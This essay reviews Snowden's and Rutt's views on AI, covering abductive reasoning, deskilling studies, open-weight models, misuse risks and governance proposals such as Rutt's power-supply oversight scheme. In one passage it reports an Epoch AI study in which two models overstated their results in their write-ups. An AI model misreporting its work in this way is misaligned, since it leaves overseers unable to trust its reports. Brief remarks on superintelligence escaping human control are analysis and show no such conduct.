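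Felin and Holweg (2024) give a more developed argument for a similar view. They describe AI as largely backward-looking and imitative, and say that people can hold beliefs that existing data does not support. Their example is powered flight. Around 1900, the record of failed flying machines gave little reason for optimism, but the Wright brothers had a theory of how a machine could fly. They used it to decide which experiments to run, and those experiments produced new data.

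This is a good account of invention, but it doesn't show that machines can't invent. How a system learned doesn't determine what it can do afterwards. Evolution works by keeping whatever happened to succeed in the past, yet it produced inventors like the Wright brothers.

People also have something very like training data in their experience. The 2024 post itself quotes Laurence Prusak's remark that intuition is compressed experience, and uses London taxi drivers as an example. In a 2010 Cognitive Edge post, *power laws abductive research*, Snowden approvingly summarised a talk in which Max Boisot said that abduction depends on coherence with prior experience. The nurse could not have suspected the pharmacist if she had never worked in a hospital.

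Human abductive reasoning often fails, too. Snowden admits that it makes people prone to conspiracy theories. He is also fond of an experiment in which 24 radiologists looked for nodules in lung scans. The researchers had put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, in the last case, and 83% of the radiologists missed it. Snowden recommends asking many people separately and looking for the few who noticed something. That is sensible, but it also suggests that AI should be compared with groups of people, since individuals can be so easily fooled.

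### New mathematics, but no new training method

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many problems of finding the best arrangement, improving even slightly on the standard approximate methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computer science. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

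This is strong evidence against the claim that AI can't produce anything new. Mathematicians check a proof by deduction, but they can't simply deduce which construction to try. Someone has to propose one that might work, which is much closer to abduction. The proof doesn't show whether the model's thinking resembled a mathematician's, but Snowden's claim was about what machines can achieve as well as how they work.

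In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a less impressive result in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human-designed one, which the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

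Feedback probably explains part of the difference. Lean can check a proof quickly and reliably, whereas an experiment on training costs money and may give an ambiguous result. A hospital manager usually gets even poorer feedback, with only one ward to observe, a wait of several months and no certainty about why errors fell. It may therefore be harder for AI to match people at management than at mathematics. However, Epoch AI set a hard test by choosing a method that had already succeeded, and most human researchers would probably have failed to invent it too.

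The models' failure shows that a gap remained in 2026, but not that it is permanent. Rutt's 50 years now look cautious. In *EP 332 Worldviews* in February 2026, three months before he died, Rutt described language and science as two great transitions in human history. Language let people pass knowledge to later generations, and science gave them a way to find out what was approximately true. He thought that artificial general intelligence and superintelligence might be a third, and that humanity was starting to leave biological evolution for something based on information. But he still spoke of humans as the only general intelligence known so far, and his favourite candidate for the next one on Earth was the raccoon, given another 30 or 40 million years.

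### Do people lose skills when they use AI?

Snowden told Rutt in 2019 that AI, on its current course, would make people less intelligent. He based this on material engagement theory, an idea from archaeology that tools have changed human minds and bodies. On Amplifying Cognition, he gave an everyday example: he can smell snow coming but his children can't. In a later interview with HappySignals, he said there was strong evidence that people who use AI lose the capacity for judgement, especially moral judgement.

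There is some evidence that people lose narrower skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to point out adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648.

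A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients. But nobody assigned the patients at random, and other things changed at the same time. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 before, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, less than they had found without it a few months earlier. Loss of skill would not explain that well unless the AI made up for only part of the loss, and the later patients may simply have been healthier.

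An experiment in a Turkish high school gives clearer evidence about people who are still learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned classes totalling nearly 1,000 students to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot designed as a tutor, or neither. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but students who had used it scored 17% lower in a later exam without it than those who had practised without AI. The tutor, which gave hints and withheld answers, raised practice scores by 127%, and its students did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

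Neither study measured moral judgement, so Snowden's broadest claim goes beyond this evidence. The school experiment does support a narrower worry he raised on OrgDev with Distinction, that people need years of routine practice before they can do the harder thinking. A junior pharmacist may learn to notice an unusual prescription by checking thousands of ordinary ones, but she may never learn this if AI does all the checking. Snowden planned to audit companies' decisions to find which routine tasks people need to keep doing for this reason, even where AI does them better. The results for the tutor suggest that the pharmacist could instead use AI that shows her the answer only after she has made her own check.

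## Should powerful language models be held back or spread widely?

Snowden and Rutt discussed large language models in April 2023, about a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. Rutt had been writing code with the models and wanted them to spread, while Snowden thought society lacked the ethical awareness to handle them. Yet both men had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4.

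### Should a language model read the journals?

Snowden wanted organisations to replace many of their reports with journals. On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt suggested that LLMs could summarise the entries and sort them into clusters, at least as a supplement to other uses of the journals. A program would first turn each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It would then group neighbouring entries, and an LLM would summarise each group. A hospital with 5,000 entries might quickly learn that 40 of them concerned a new infusion pump, even if nobody had created a category for it.

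Snowden said he had started experimenting, but he described a different use. He was breaking management methods from many suppliers into their smallest coherent parts. A machine could remember all the parts, which no person could, and assemble a suitable combination for each situation. The main difficulty would be judging whether a new combination works, because few people have tested even the existing methods.

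Rutt's proposal conflicts with the principle behind SenseMaker, though neither man mentioned this. About ten minutes earlier, Snowden had said he did not want anyone else interpreting people's stories, or aggregating them before they were needed.

Suppose two nurses each write that the pharmacist phoned twice during the drug round. One was glad of the advice, and the other lost count of the tablets. If they wrote only that sentence, a program would group the two entries, and the summary might mention frequent calls from the pharmacy. But the nurses could place their dots far apart in a SenseMaker triangle, and the managers need to know about that disagreement.

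The two approaches could still work together if the nurses interpreted their entries first. Snowden already asks medical staff to notice where their reading of a patient's story differs from the patient's own. An LLM could add a third reading, and managers could start with the entries where the readings differ most.

Since then, Snowden has mostly talked about using human interpretation to train AI. He said on Amplifying Cognition in December 2023 that he originally developed SenseMaker to produce balanced training data. He later told HappySignals that people who use AI should design its training data and not rely on LLMs, which learn from whatever data their makers could collect. Designing the data is practical for an alert system that learns from a few thousand reports, but an LLM needs trillions of words, which nobody could collect this way.

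The Cynefin Company's website still lists participants' own interpretation as part of SenseMaker. *Where Machines Work Best and Why Humans Remain Indispensable*, an email from the company that circulated in early 2026, recommends deciding what to give to machines by looking first at the kind of situation, instead of debating what machines can do. But a manager still has to know whether the machine can do the job, and what machines can do has changed a great deal since 2023.

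Who runs the model also matters. A hospital that sends its journals to an outside company's LLM is trusting that company with its staff's private accounts. It could avoid this by downloading an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are available to anyone, and running it on its own computers.

### One letter, two reasons

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to one. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would check compliance. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities and legal liability for harm caused by AI. More than 31,000 people signed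 it, but the leading laboratories did not pause.

Rutt called his own reason for signing "sneaky". He thought open-source developers were about six months behind the large companies, and he wanted to give them time to catch up. He believed this would empower "the periphery", his term for people outside the big institutions, and that this was worth some drawbacks.

The letter's wording did allow for this. The pause applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, so developers of less powerful systems could have carried on. But the letter also called for liability for harm caused by AI, and a developer who is liable has good reason not to publish a model that anyone can alter.

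Snowden's reason was closer to the letter's stated purpose. He worried that LLMs had already written their first malware and that many of the people building them did not understand the ethical implications. He did not object to openness in general, since he had published his own methods as open source and considered himself part of the open-source movement. But those methods carry less risk, since a badly run estuarine mapping session usually wastes no more than an afternoon.

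Rutt told Spencer Greenberg, in Clearer Thinking's *Large language models, deep peace, and the meaning crisis* (2023), that the letter accomplished nothing, and compared it to a mouse urinating on the blade of a bulldozer. The interview came out on 1 June, but Rutt described Stability AI's first language models as the previous day's news, so he seems to have recorded it around 20 April, just after the Snowden episode appeared. He did not tell Greenberg that he had signed. His two statements about the letter are compatible if he saw his signature as a low-stakes bet, but he was clearly not trying to slow AI down for safety.

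### How far behind are the open models?

Rutt told Greenberg that an open-source model would probably match GPT-4 within six months, and that the best closed models would stay about six months ahead. Matching GPT-4 took longer than he predicted. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, the first open-weight model widely considered a match for it, came out in July 2024, 15 months after the interview.

His second forecast has held up better. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had lagged the best models by about three months on average. They were still some months behind in December 2026. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much to use.

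These comparisons leave out models that companies keep to themselves. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reports that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The full gap is therefore wider than the comparisons suggest.

The periphery also depends on large companies more than Rutt expected. He thought a single cryptocurrency investor could pay for a competitive model, and he hoped developers would publish their training text and code as well as the finished parameters. But strong open-weight models have come from well-funded companies such as Meta and Amazon, and most developers keep the training text to themselves. Even so, downloading a model gives people, including criminals, real independence, because its maker can't then take it back, raise the price or watch what they do with it.

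### Does an LLM add much to the internet?

When Snowden brought up malware, Rutt replied that people could already learn to make nerve gas from the internet. Snowden said they could not do it as fast, and Rutt conceded that it was neither as fast nor as easy. They did not settle how much difference an LLM makes.

Hong and colleagues measured this for biology in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either LLMs or only the internet. The tasks modelled the steps of building a virus from genetic material. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed all the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

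This result supports Rutt, but so few people finished that the study could have missed a substantial effect. The LLM group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that an LLM made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although their data were compatible with anything from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling. The models have also improved since mid-2025. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the company's lower risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which covers existing weapons.

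The evidence on malware is more favourable to Snowden. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to write several versions of a ransomware program and sold them for $400 to $1,200 each. The seller seemed unable to write the difficult parts without help. Anthropic banned the account, which it could do because Claude runs on servers where the company can look for misuse.

Greenberg had asked Rutt about this advantage of closed models. Rutt said he was not very worried about bad actors using open ones, because nobody could stop the technology and people would have to deal with it. But even if some misuse is inevitable, a company may still reduce it by banning criminals.

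AI also helps people find the software flaws that attackers exploit. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports more than 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, but because that share has held steady, the number exploited has roughly doubled too.

Defenders use the same models to find and repair flaws, so a six-month delay before a model becomes freely available could be useful if they work quickly. According to VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, software maintainers had fixed 217, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to them (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, November 2026). A short delay helps most if somebody also pays for the repairs.

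### Would ethics training help?

Snowden told Rutt that no software engineer should leave college without basic training in ethics. He gave the example of a group in New Zealand building an avatar that talked to people about their mental-health problems. He asked the developers what they would do when somebody used it to cause a breakdown. They doubted that anyone would, but he said he had checked and people were already using their technology that way. Rutt said TikTok was doing the same thing, intentionally or not.

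The developers in Snowden's story meant well but were not suspicious enough. A course would have helped them if it had taught them to imagine, as security testers do, how a stranger might abuse their work. Reminding engineers of their duties seems to achieve less. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave ethical dilemmas to 63 students and 105 professional developers. Those shown their profession's code of ethics made much the same choices as the others.

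A full course might do more than a code, but it would not change the mind of someone who wants to cause a breakdown. The developers could block that person from using an avatar on their own servers, but not from using a downloaded copy.

### Who should control AI?

By December 2023, Snowden was more worried about politics than about engineers' education. He said on Amplifying Cognition that his greatest concern was the lack of political control over AI. He said a few extremely rich people from one culture were making decisions for the world, and that people who wanted to restrain AI had just lost to people who expected it to save humanity. He was apparently referring to OpenAI, whose board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, the month before and then had to take him back.

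Snowden did not say which rules he wanted or who should enforce them, though his two fears call for different remedies. Keeping powerful models off the internet makes them harder for criminals to misuse, but leaves them in the hands of the rich people he distrusts. Publishing them gives others access too, but makes criminal misuse easier. Public control of the companies might reduce both dangers, but only if governments are competent and trustworthy enough to exercise it.

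His environmental case against LLMs is weaker. In the summary of his HappySignals interview, he calls them the biggest contributor to global warming, but all data centres together use only a few per cent of the world's electricity. He also says the human brain runs on about four megawatts. It uses about 20 watts, which would have strengthened his argument.

Rutt also took the dangers of AI seriously and listed six for Greenberg, including superintelligence that escapes human control, people handing over decisions to AI until they can no longer make them themselves, and deliberate misuse of existing AI. His examples of misuse were China's facial recognition and more manipulative advertising. These examples help to explain why open models did not worry him much, since governments and large companies would have powerful AI anyway.

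By October 2025, Rutt was also warning about misuse that would not require a government. In *Nate Soares on Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, he said people might use AI to create a cross between Ebola and the common cold. He said he had signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He had also recently become chairman of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, which hopes to make a computer conscious, and he admitted that doing this wrong might speed up a disaster.

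His guest, Nate Soares, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence. Soares wanted a treaty under which an international body would monitor specialised AI chips and prevent larger training runs. The treaty would also ban much of the research on making AI smarter than people. Anyone could keep up to eight unmonitored Nvidia H100 chips, worth more than $100,000 altogether.

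Rutt tentatively called this a mistake. Companies compete for money and countries for power, so each would keep building for fear that the others would. He thought a doomed campaign for a treaty would also draw attention away from more immediate dangers, such as engineered diseases. Soares disagreed, because in his experience politicians who realise that AI can be powerful start to notice both problems.

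Rutt proposed a "priesthood of the power supply" instead. Its members would supervise every facility able to generate a megawatt or more, and the power going into any data centre with more than eight H100s. If they believed somebody was doing something dangerous, they could cut the connections into data centres. If that failed, they could shut off the electricity to a region or the whole world. Otherwise AI could keep advancing at full speed. Rutt admitted that this would be almost as hard to agree on as a ban, and Soares thought it even less likely to work.

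Soares was probably right, since a government that refuses to let foreigners count its chips is very unlikely to let them shut off its power stations. The plan would also do little about engineered diseases, because a criminal could run a capable downloaded model on eight H100s, which need only about ten kilowatts. It might not even stop superintelligence. Earlier in the same episode, Rutt recalled estimating with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a symbolic system could reach human level on less than a megawatt. If such a system were hidden in an ordinary office building, the priests might have to cut power to the whole city to turn it off.
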